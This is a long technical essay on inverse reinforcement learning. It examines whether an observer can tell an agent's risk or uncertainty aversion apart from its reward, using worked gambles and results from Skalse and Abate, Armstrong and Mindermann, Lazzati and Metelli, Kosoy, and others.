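A Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities depend on a factor $\beta$, which multiplies the value of every action and so sets how strongly the agent favours better ones. If $\beta$ is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers differences in value that are twice as large as the true ones, but this error is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong $\beta$ is the only error that preserves the full ranking of policies for this planner. For an entropy-regularised agent, the only such error is a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, no error in that assumption is safe, even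 when the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies.

For an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, the weaker standard of identifying the best policies allows many more errors. The observer still identifies those policies correctly if the real agent takes every action with positive probability and takes the actions with the highest expected return most often.

Skalse and Abate don't analyse risk attitude. They note that none of the three planners represents human risk aversion and leave planners that do, such as prospect theory, for later work. But their condition still applies to cautious agents. A robust agent that makes occasional mistakes will usually take the sure 4, although the gamble has the higher average return, so it fails the condition. An observer who mistakes it for a Boltzmann-rational agent will infer a reward that makes playing safe best on average, when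 the agent's actual reward, money, makes gambling best on average.

A very small error in the assumed discount factor can also lead a helper to the wrong decision. Suppose an agent accepts an offer, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99. One reward consistent with the choice is −985 now and 1,000 at the next step, because $-985 + 0.99 \times 1000 = 5$. If the true discount factor is 0.98, the offer is worth $-985 + 980 = -5$ under the same reward. A helper who used this reward with the correct discount factor would refuse an offer that the agent accepts. With larger rewards that nearly cancel, an even smaller error would reverse the decision.

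Errors about the dynamics work the same way. Suppose an agent values a bet on a coin flip at 5. An observer who thinks the coin is fair can explain this with a reward of 1,005 for heads and −995 for tails. If the probability of heads is really 0.49, the bet is worth −15 under that reward.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for exact opposites. They prove that, for all three planners, an observer who has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong can get no guarantee better than 0.5. The discount factor result holds only if the agent's actions affect what happens next. Even an observer who has everything right may infer a reward that, in a new environment with slightly different dynamics, is at a distance of 1 from the true one.

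This matters for uncertainty attitudes because a robust agent behaves much like one with different beliefs about the dynamics. The robust agent in the example evaluates its gambles as if the probability of winning were 0.3, so an observer who assumes it uses 0.5 is wrong by 0.2. The theorem doesn't cover this case exactly, because the robust agent's worst-case model changes with its reward.

These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the observations, but not that an algorithm is likely to choose it. Few observers would explain a preference of 5 by two reward terms of about 1,000 that almost cancel, and an observer could exclude such rewards by assumption. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to very wrong rewards, but their proof uses rewards so close to zero that the agent hardly cares what it does, and they consider such rewards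 unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which assuming the wrong planner sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate planner reduced them.

### Utilities that agree only on the evidence

A helper who knows the reward can still infer the wrong utility, because utilities that fit the same policy may differ elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli's Propositions 4.1 to 4.4 describe such differences. For example, take the earlier utilities $x^{0.7}$ and $x^{0.3}$, scaled so that 0 has utility 0 and 10 has utility 10. The sure 4 has a utility of 5.27 under the first and 7.60 under the second. The even gamble is worth 5 under both, so both fit an agent that chooses the sure 4.

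Proposition 4.1 concerns changes in the transition probabilities. For example, if the probability of winning rises to 0.6, the gamble is worth 6. Gambling is then best under the first utility and playing safe is best under the second, so no policy is best for both. A helper who acts on the wrong utility loses the agent 0.73 or 1.60 units of utility, depending on which is correct. Proposition 4.2 covers changes in the rewards, such as a larger prize.

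Even if nothing changes, a helper can go wrong by optimising a utility compatible with the agent's behaviour instead of copying the agent's policy. With an exponent of about 0.756, the sure 4 has a utility of 5, the same as the gamble's expected utility. The agent's choice still fits this utility, but a helper who optimises it might gamble. If the agent's real exponent is 0.3, the agent then loses 2.60 in expected utility. Proposition 4.3 describes such a case, with a loss of at least 1.

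The last proposition is about judging how good a policy is for the agent. Here, the two utilities give playing safe values that differ by 2.33, although playing safe is the best choice under both. In Lazzati and Metelli's own case, the largest such difference for any policy is 1.

Each of the four propositions is a claim that such cases exist, not that they are common. In the example, the utilities $x^{0.7}$ and $x^{0.3}$ lead to different advice only if the probability of winning is between about 0.53 and 0.76. Outside that range, a helper can act without knowing which utility is correct.

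### Acting without choosing an explanation

If the compatible explanations give different advice, the helper can look for an action that does tolerably well under all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes this as a general method. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one, without reporting how large the loss might be if that reward is wrong.

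Their alternative starts from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all rewards that fit the data. Let $L(r, x)$ be the loss from decision $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The loss can be regret, if the decision is which policy to follow. The method chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\ L(r, x)$$

If the true reward is in $\mathcal{F}$, the actual loss can't exceed this smallest worst-case loss. The helper can calculate this bound before acting. If it is too high, the helper needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

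Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward, so $\mathcal{F}$ contains only rewards. The same rule applies if the set contains pairs of planner and reward. In the choice between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100, the losses by the agent's own valuation are:

| Helper's action | If the agent is robust | If the agent pays a fee of 2 |
|---|---|---|
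| Take the sure 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |

A helper that must pick one action takes the sure 40, which limits the loss to 8. If it can randomise, it gambles with probability 4/9, which limits the expected loss to about 4.4 under either explanation.

The helper needs a common unit to compare losses under different explanations, so the table uses sure payments. Raw utilities wouldn't work, because multiplying one agent's utility by ten changes none of its choices but makes its losses look ten times as large. An agent with square-root utility values the gamble at a sure 25, so it would lose 15 by getting the gamble instead of the sure 40. Adding this explanation to the table therefore strengthens the case for the sure 40.

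Lazzati and Metelli also developed Rob-ReL, an algorithm that estimates how strongly somebody prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in expected return that any compatible reward allows, and reports the midpoint. In a small simulation, Alice, the simulated person, cares about objects along a road, and the algorithm receives one demonstration and five comparisons that agree with her reward. The compatible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary compatible reward could give an error as large as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. But the range includes both negative and positive differences, so the data don't establish which policy Alice prefers.

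The guarantee depends on what the helper includes in the set. If the set leaves out the true explanation, the loss can exceed the calculated limit. If the set includes every reward, Everitt and colleagues' bound applies, so no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

Minimising the worst-case loss can also be very cautious, because it ignores how likely each explanation is. Suppose the helper is 99% confident that the agent pays the fee. The sure 40 then has an expected loss of $0.99 \times 8 = 7.92$, and the gamble has an expected loss of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.10$. A helper who minimises expected loss would gamble at any confidence above 5/9, so they gamble here. A helper who minimises the worst-case loss and has to pick one action still takes the 40.

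Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over the compatible rewards. A robust planner takes the same attitude to a set of probability models. So a helper that doesn't decide what the agent's attitude to uncertainty is must still adopt one of its own. Someone who sees the helper take the sure 40 can't tell whether it is guarding against several explanations or is convinced that the agent distrusts the odds.

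## Whether a preference for simple explanations breaks the tie

A helper that knew how likely each explanation was could weigh the possible losses instead of preparing for the worst. Scientists often rank theories that fit the same data by simplicity, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that this rule cannot pick out a person's real planner and reward. They proved part of this conclusion and conjectured the rest, and neither part deals specifically with attitudes to uncertainty.

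### Counting the bits in an explanation

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A simplicity prior gives an object with complexity $K$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

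An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language $L$, so Armstrong and Mindermann write it as $K_L$. Between any two languages it differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They mention a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation of a person and all other explanations are extremely long. With a free choice of language, one can make any explanation the simplest, and how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

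Armstrong and Mindermann get around this by asking only that a language have short programs for six operations:

- Apply a planner to a reward, which gives the policy.
- Turn a policy into the planner that always returns it.
- Turn a policy into the reward for conformity, $R_\pi$.
- Attach a zero reward to a planner.
- Attach the greedy planner to a reward.
- Negate both the planner and the reward.

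Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate pairs, such as the one describing an agent that acts purely out of habit. A language is "c-reasonable" if neither these chains nor negation add more than $c$ bits to the description of any pair.

Proposition 7 then follows from the shortest pair compatible with the policy. Running that pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and a degenerate pair built from the policy is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest pair. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and $c$ is 200, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. By Proposition 8, a pair and its negation also differ in length by at most $c$ bits, because negating twice restores the original.

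An explanation 200 bits longer than another, however, is about $10^{60}$ times less probable under the simplicity prior, so someone who trusted the prior exactly could still choose between them with confidence. But small differences in length depend on the programming language. Consider a program that gives each action a number and takes the action with the smallest. A control engineer would call the numbers costs and the agent rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the same program might describe an agent that always does what it wants least. The program has the same length on both readings.

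An observer who considers only differences in attitude to uncertainty rules out planners that minimise their own reward or ignore it. The reward $R_\pi$ is still possible, and it is only slightly more complex than the policy itself.

### Is the sensible explanation longer?

Proposition 7 does not rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest of all, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a pair matching human judgements about rationality is not close to the minimum length. They argue for this but do not prove it, and they point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

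They first argue that a sensible pair of planner and reward must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to say how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy contains the same quirks, so every compatible pair has to reproduce them. This detail therefore makes the sensible pair long, but not necessarily longer than the alternatives.

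A better argument is that human judgements about what is rational vary and can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So even if we know the policy, we also need information about who is judging, and perhaps about what they have just heard. This applies directly to caution because the participants disagreed about whether a particular attitude to risk is a mistake.

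Suppose a thousand judges would each endorse a different pair. Singling out one of these pairs takes about 10 bits on top of whatever they have in common. If building a degenerate pair from the policy takes 50 bits, the sensible pairs could still be shorter. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. For example, the shortest program for the first million digits of $\sqrt 2$ probably calculates $\sqrt 2$, and that program also determines all the later digits.

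Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one. They call this indicative rather than a proof, which seems right.

Critics have objected that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can always construct a degenerate pair of empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data can change the relative probability of the two, but either can be used for prediction. The choice between rewards does matter, because a helper maximises the reward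 it has inferred, and two rewards that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite actions.

I would not say the critics have refuted Conjecture 9, only that nobody has yet established it.

### Robust and risk-neutral explanations

In the original gamble, each of the three readings of the agent's caution adds one number to the description of an agent that wants money: an exponent of 0.5, a margin of 0.2 around the nominal probability, or a fee of 2. A preference for simple explanations therefore barely favours any of them. In larger problems, we can say more by measuring the translations. Armstrong and Mindermann do not make this comparison, so the derivation below is new.

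Suppose the program gets the environment, including the nominal model, for free. A robust pair consists of a planner with model set $\mathcal{Q}$ and a reward $R$. A short program can solve the robust Bellman equation, calculate the translated reward $R'$ and attach a risk-neutral planner. The length of this translator, $c_1$, does not depend on how complicated the agent is. Going back requires the model set again, plus another short translator of length $c_2$:

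$$K(p_{\text{neutral}}, R') \le K(p_{\mathcal{Q}}, R) + c_1$$

$$K(p_{\mathcal{Q}}, R) \le K(p_{\text{neutral}}, R') + K(\mathcal{Q}) + c_2$$

The robust explanation can therefore be much longer than the risk-neutral one, but never much shorter. Suppose a robust agent faces 1,000 gambles and has a different degree of doubt about each, which takes 10 bits to state. In 400 of them, it gets the same payoff whether it wins or loses, so the penalty in $R'$ is zero. The robust description still has to include the 4,000 bits that state the agent's doubts about those 400 gambles, while the translated reward leaves them out. A simplicity prior would favour risk neutrality here even though the agent really has all 1,000 doubts.

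Simplicity favours risk neutrality only weakly here, because it counts against one particular model set rather than robustness in general. The observer could replace the agent's 1,000 doubts with a single rule, such as "every probability may be off by 0.2", and adjust the reward to compensate. That robust pair fits the same policy and is only slightly longer than the risk-neutral one, so a preference for short explanations does little to settle whether the agent distrusts its model at all.

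The derivation also assumes that the nominal model is given, so the bits needed to describe it aren't counted. Kosoy described to Filan how one might build a simplicity prior over convex sets of distributions by taking the programs that ordinarily generate hypotheses and letting them consult an oracle wherever the hypothesis leaves something open. Under such a prior, stating 1,000 win probabilities at 10 bits each takes 10,000 bits, but stating that each could be anything takes hardly any. If the observer has to describe the agent's beliefs from scratch, the robust explanation may well be the shorter one.

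An agent with exponential utility and its counterpart with multiplier preferences are the same planner, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity. The exponential formula is shorter than a minimum over all models, but both describe the same function.

### One reward for many environments

The best defence of simplicity is that an observer normally sees an agent in many environments. Suppose the robust agent, with its margin of 0.2, faces 1,000 gambles with different prizes, each against a sure payment. "It wants money and allows for an error of 0.2" explains all its choices. The risk-neutral explanation needs a different fee for each gamble, which takes 10,000 bits at 10 bits per fee, and this difference in length looks like overwhelming evidence for distrust.

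But a rule can replace the list of fees. If losing pays nothing, the fee is always a fifth of the prize, which takes no longer to state than the margin of 0.2. In longer problems the rule is more complicated, but there always is one, since the translated reward can be calculated for each environment. If the explanation that uses this rule is 300 bits longer than the robust explanation after 1,000 environments, it is still 300 bits longer after a million. The two explanations also predict the same choices everywhere, so further observation can't change their relative probability.

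Someone who trusted the prior completely would still treat a gap of 300 bits as decisive. They might even be right about a machine whose program consists of a robust planner and a reward for money. But they would wrongly reach the same conclusion about a risk-neutral trader whose government sets a tax on each gamble by the same calculation. The gap also depends on the language, and one with a built-in command for translated rewards would shrink or reverse it.

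Requiring one fixed reward that depends only on money separates the explanations, because it rules out the changing fees, however short the rule behind them. The observer may have good reasons for this requirement, but program length does not justify it.

### Charging for computation

Some of the strange explanations are slow to run, which suggests penalising computation time as well as length. To find the best action under $R_\pi$, the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Let $l$ be the combined length of the programs for the planner and the reward, and $t$ the time they take to produce the policy. The measures, each minimised over all suitable programs, are

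$$Kt = l + \log t, \qquad KT = l + t$$

According to their Proposition 10, neither solves the problem. The planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner can be just as fast if it has access to the reward's source code, because it can detect that the code is a copy of the policy in a thin wrapper and run the policy once.

The same reasoning applies to the translated reward. Suppose solving the robust problem takes a million steps, and solving the risk-neutral problem afterwards takes another million. The measure $Kt$, with logarithms to base 2, adds only one bit for doubling the time. $KT$ adds a million, which would be enough to decide in favour of the robust explanation. But if the risk-neutral planner may read source code, it can recognise a translated reward and return the robust agent's policy directly. It is still a risk-neutral planner,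 because it gives the right policy for every reward. A prior on computation time therefore helps only if the observer also forbids this shortcut.

Armstrong and Mindermann also reject limits on the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Another suggestion was to require the two parts to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but one can still satisfy it by dividing the states into two groups and using a different degenerate pair in each. For a cautious agent, the requirement would favour some mixture of distrust and dislike of gambling, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

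### Simple rewards for a known planner

A preference for simplicity helps more when the planner is already fixed. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study an entropy-regularised agent whose reward may change over time. The observer knows the environment and the policy at every step. As in Cao and colleagues' result, the state values remain undetermined, and here they can also differ at each time step.

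Shehab and colleagues narrow down the possible rewards by looking for the one that changes least often, which they describe as an application of Occam's razor. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends each interval as far as a single constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new one. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes, in polynomial time. They also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features, such as distance and safety, whose weights may vary. Finding the fewest features is harder, and they only approximate the solution.

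Now suppose the agent is robust and its reward for money stays constant. For the first ten rounds it allows for win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 in the original gamble, and then better evidence narrows the range to 0.45 to 0.55. Its choices are noisy, but it mostly plays safe at first and mostly gambles later. An algorithm that assumes the agent trusts the even odds will infer that the reward changed once, from a fee of 2 to a fee of 0.5 after ten rounds. An algorithm that assumes a robust planner with the right model sets will infer no change in reward. This should not count in favour of the robust explanation, because that explanation puts the change in the model set instead. A fair comparison would need a way to weigh changes in reward against changes in the model set.

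Earlier work has the same limitation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that puts a simplicity prior on utility functions but assumes a fixed planner that usually takes the best action and occasionally acts at random. The paper's own measure of how goal-directed a system is adapts the entropy framework of inverse reinforcement learning.

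### Scoring a utility by how well the agent serves it

Kosoy has proposed a measure that rejects $R_\pi$ without fixing the planner in full. A utility function gets a high score if it is simple and if the agent's policy $\pi$ serves it much better than a randomly chosen policy would:

$$\text{score}(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\big] - K(U)$$

The probability of $U$ is then proportional to $2^{\text{score}(U)}$. Reversing the sign of the reward no longer works, because an agent that is good at getting money scores badly when the reward is for losing it.

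Take 20 gambles at even odds, each against a sure 4. The prize is 10 in twelve of them and 20 in the other eight. The robust agent, with its lowest win probability of 0.3, plays safe when the prize is 10 and gambles when it is 20. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to make the 20 choices. For easy counting, let the random policy be equally likely to be any of them:

| Utility | How the score averages over outcomes | Policies that do at least as well | Bits before subtracting $K(U)$ |
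|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Even odds | 24,204 | 5.4 |
| Money, less 2 per gamble | Even odds | 1 | 20 |
| Money | Worst case, from 0.3 | 1 | 20 |

If the score uses the even odds, the fee is worth including as long as describing it takes less than about 14.6 bits. If the score uses the worst case, money alone does equally well, apart from the bits needed to describe the model set. The observer's choice of average therefore largely determines which attitude the agent appears to have. An earlier version of Kosoy's measure also lets the agent's beliefs vary and penalizes unusual ones, so it allows a further explanation in which the agent is an ordinary Bayesian who puts the chance of winning at 0.3.

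The uniform count gives the utility for conformity, $R_\pi$, too high a score, because $R_\pi$ also gets 20 bits and the policy it rewards, "gamble only if the prize is 20", has a short description. Kosoy therefore draws the random policy from a simplicity prior. The draw then matches the observed policy with probability roughly $2^{-K(\pi)}$, and a match does as well as the observed policy under any utility, so no utility can get much more than $K(\pi)$ bits. Describing $R_\pi$ takes about $K(\pi)$ bits, which leaves it with a score near zero. To do better, a utility must be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* similarly defines an agent's "telos" as the difference in complexity between its behaviour and the simplest utility function that corresponds to it.

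This is a problem for agents that plan explicitly. If a short program can calculate the policy from the utility, then $K(\pi)$ exceeds $K(U)$ by little more than the length of the planner, and the score can't be large however well the agent plans. A reader raised a version of this problem in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023). Kosoy replied that she regards the measure without computational limits as a toy model, and that a realistic one would have to take computation into account. Planning well takes a lot of computation even when the program is short, so the agent could score higher on such a measure.

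Kosoy had also conjectured that a sufficiently capable agent has an essentially unique utility function, which would go against Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. In the same discussion she conceded that the conjecture as stated is false. An optimal policy stays optimal if we change the utility to zero, its lowest possible value, for everything that happens after an action the policy never chooses. But the altered utility may be wrong about exactly those actions that a helper would need to consider to do better than the agent.

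## Normative assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer who has all the behavioural evidence, and can't rely on simplicity to choose between explanations, needs a normative assumption to decide what the agent wants. They mean a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that the observer can't learn from observation. An example is the assumption that nobody turns down a higher average payoff except by mistake.

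Armstrong and Mindermann think people already share some normative assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so behaviour and simplicity alone can't explain the agreement. This is a good argument that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. The agreement also has limits, since a 1984 study by Miller, which they cite, found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

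### Restricting the reward or the attitude

The agent in the earlier example chooses a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0. Many methods assume risk neutrality by default, but that assumption can mean two things. If it describes how the agent reasons, all caution must come from unusual wants, and this choice shows that winning 10 is worth at most 8 to the agent. If it is a standard for good reasoning, the agent may well value money at face value, and playing safe is a mistake that costs it 1 on average. All caution then counts as error, even in someone with good reasons to doubt the odds.

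We could instead assume that rewards depend only on outcomes. This rules out the penalty of 2 for gambling and the reward for conformity, $R_\pi$. It doesn't rule out an agent that values the win at 6, since winning is an outcome. The earlier bet on a trusted coin for the same prize can test that explanation.

The assumption that people care only about outcomes fails for those who also care about the acts themselves. Someone who refuses all bets for religious reasons would look extremely averse to risk, or extremely distrustful of the odds. A helper who believed this might buy them far more insurance than they want. The observer also has to decide what counts as an outcome, because "having gambled" could be one.

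Economists often assume that choices with known odds reveal an agent's tastes and choices with unknown odds reveal its beliefs. When an agent has refused a bet with unknown odds, the observer can offer it a lottery that it knows has even odds. If the agent refuses again, the observer attributes its caution to taste. If it accepts, the observer attributes the first refusal to doubts about the odds. This assumption may be wrong because agents may not believe the odds they are told, and some people may dislike not knowing the odds, which would be a taste rather than a belief.

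Choices with unknown odds may also reflect faulty perception. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares an agent that perceives its rewards with errors with an unbiased agent in a different, "effective" environment. For example, suppose a slot machine pays out half the time, but a player remembers 40% of wins as losses. The player records a win 30% of the time, and so learns the same odds as a player with a perfect memory at a machine that pays out 30% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices and doesn't know the machines' true odds can't tell the two players apart.

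### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The seemingly safe assumption that people usually do something sensible for their goals gives an absurd result when applied to the gamble alone. Playing safe earns 1 less on average than gambling, so it is a mistake for a risk-neutral agent that wants to gain money but the best choice for one that wants to lose it. Judged by this single choice, the agent therefore looks more rational if it wants to lose money.

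Evidence from other tasks corrects this. Suppose the agent also faces 99 choices between a sure 4 and a sure 10, and always takes the 10. Its total loss over the 100 choices is 1 if it wants money and 594 if it wants to lose money.

But assuming that the agent nearly maximises expected return still doesn't reveal a bias. An agent that wants money but loses 2 units of reward whenever it gambles makes no mistakes in any of the 100 choices, so it looks more rational than an agent that wants money and plays safe by mistake. If the observer forbids rewards for actions, a reward equal to the square root of each payoff also explains all 100 choices without mistakes. The assumption always favours treating the agent's caution as part of its reward. To conclude that the caution is a bias, an observer needs a further assumption about what people want.

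Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far such assumptions go in practice. They replaced the assumed planner with a neural network that learns how the demonstrator plans. They always assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and they added one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the reward for some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and then infers the reward in the others.
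- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusts its planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

Knowing the reward in some tasks helps economists too. Rawat and Rust give the example of a server whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If the observer can assume this reward, they can learn more about the server's beliefs from the server's choices.

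Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward. Besides an optimal agent, there were agents that planned only a few steps ahead, gave in to temptation, planned around temptation, or had too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve demonstrators in all. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the highest possible true reward this obtained:

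| Method | Average over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the optimal starting point, the network found a planner and a reward that together predicted the demonstrators very well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, this pair predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the pair learned from an optimal start. Yet the first pair's reward was almost useless to a helper, so better predictions were not evidence of a better reward.

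The results are less informative about caution. The underconfident agent takes long detours around dangers it is unlikely to meet, much as a cautious agent would. For this demonstrator, learning both the planner and the reward, starting from a planner trained to be optimal, achieved 88.5%, and assuming optimality achieved 88.0%. An exact planning algorithm that did not model the bias achieved 98.9%. The neural network's imprecision therefore lowered the score more than the bias did. Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion about learned planners in general. The measure can also miss errors, since a helper can do well by finding the best square and staying there, even if it is wrong about the other rewards.

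### Inferring preferences and biases together

An observer can use a short list of biases that psychologists have already described instead of a flexible network. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their algorithm compares agents with different preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting, and calculates how probable each one is given a few observed actions.

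In Evans and colleagues' main example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes into the donut shop. An algorithm that assumes the person has no biases would infer that they like donuts, or treat the walk towards the café as noise. Evans and colleagues' algorithm also considers the possibility that the person is a naive hyperbolic discounter, who prefers the café from a distance but gives in to temptation when near the donuts. That explanation requires the person to value the café more than the donuts, but not much more.

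Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the person choose the café twice. They rated explanations from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated was that the person gave in to temptation or, when the person took a long way round, avoided it. In the second experiment, participants didn't know the person's habits or what the person knew about the shops. In their own words, 31 people explained one walk and 40 explained the other. They mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation, and their three most likely explanations were the same as the algorithm's.

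In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two of which ended at a donut shop and one at the café. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so too. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, with a 95% margin of 7 percentage points. If each participant gave one answer, 7 points is only one standard error, and the 95% range would run from about 40% to 68%, which is consistent with an even split.

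Even perfect agreement between the algorithm and people would show only that they share normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues justify the comparison by citing people's everyday expertise in reading others, but they also call finding another standard a priority. Their algorithm's assumptions come from its list of possible biases and its initial probabilities, which are uniform within chosen limits. If we applied the same method to the gamble, with square-root utility, distrust and a fee as the three candidates, all three would predict "play safe" with certainty, so observing that choice would leave their probabilities unchanged.

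### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

If the observer does know the agent's planner, an unusual attitude to uncertainty need not be a problem. Suppose the prize is worth either 10 or 14 to the agent. A risk-neutral agent gambles in both cases, so its choice doesn't show which value is correct. The robust agent, with a lowest win probability of 0.3, values the gamble at 3 in one case and 4.2 in the other. It plays safe in the first and gambles in the second, so an observer who knows how it reasons can read off the value of the prize. (If the value were 6 or 10, only the risk-neutral agent's choice would be informative.)

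Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect with simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They altered the parts of Bellman's equation one at a time to create eight types of irrational planner, such as short-sighted, noisy and optimistic ones. They observed each planner in 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions, and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible rewards. When the observer knew the planner exactly, seven of the eight types could be more informative than a rational agent at the right strength of bias. After 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism gave the best results.

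They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward. The observer's average log loss was 1.383, where 0 is perfect and guessing uniformly among the four gives $\log 4 \approx 1.386$. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

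If the observer assumes the wrong planner, the advantage disappears. Treating biased agents as noisily rational could give worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. An observer who chose the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for anyone who has to guess how strong an agent's distrust is, but the observer in these simulations was told the type of bias.

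Chan and colleagues call a planner irrational if it ever accepts a lower expected return than it could have had. By that definition, the robust agent is irrational whenever its caution lowers its expected return. Their pessimist shifts probability towards bad outcomes by the same exponential formula as the distrustful agent with multiplier preferences, but doesn't add the compensation for departing from the nominal model. At a strength that corresponds to $\theta = 10$, the pessimist values the original gamble at 2.69, compared with 3.80 for the distrustful agent.

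The only type that never improved on the rational agent was one that passes each reward through a curve based on prospect theory. Chan and colleagues point out that this agent is equivalent to a rational agent with a transformed reward. Whether it has a bias or unusual wants therefore depends entirely on which reward the observer treats as true.

Later work has modelled more biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who notice only part of a task and plan with that simplified picture. It looks for the attention biases that make the observed actions most probable, summing over all the pictures the person might have had. This requires the possible pictures to be few enough to enumerate, and the paper leaves open the question of when such biases can be identified.

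### Looking inside the agent

In Appendix C of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using evidence from the agent's internal workings. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and think she is ahead because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she is behind because of his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain her call.

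Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants money if they assume that variable names such as "card estimate" mean what they appear to mean. This normative assumption is much harder to justify for a brain, which doesn't have labelled variables.

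The same approach could separate explanations that predict the same choices. An agent with exponential utility and its distrustful counterpart choose identically for every reward, but the first agent's program might calculate an average of exponentials while the second's searches for a harmful model. The observer would still have to interpret the program, because the exponential formula is also the quickest way to calculate the worst case, and a programmer who distrusted the model might use it.

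Armstrong's 2019 research agenda extends this idea to people. It proposes looking for partial preferences in the mental models people use to compare imagined situations, then combining these preferences into a single utility function. This again requires an assumption about what an inner comparison means, because someone who recoils when imagining losing the gamble may hate losing or may be overestimating how likely it is.

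### Asking people what they regret

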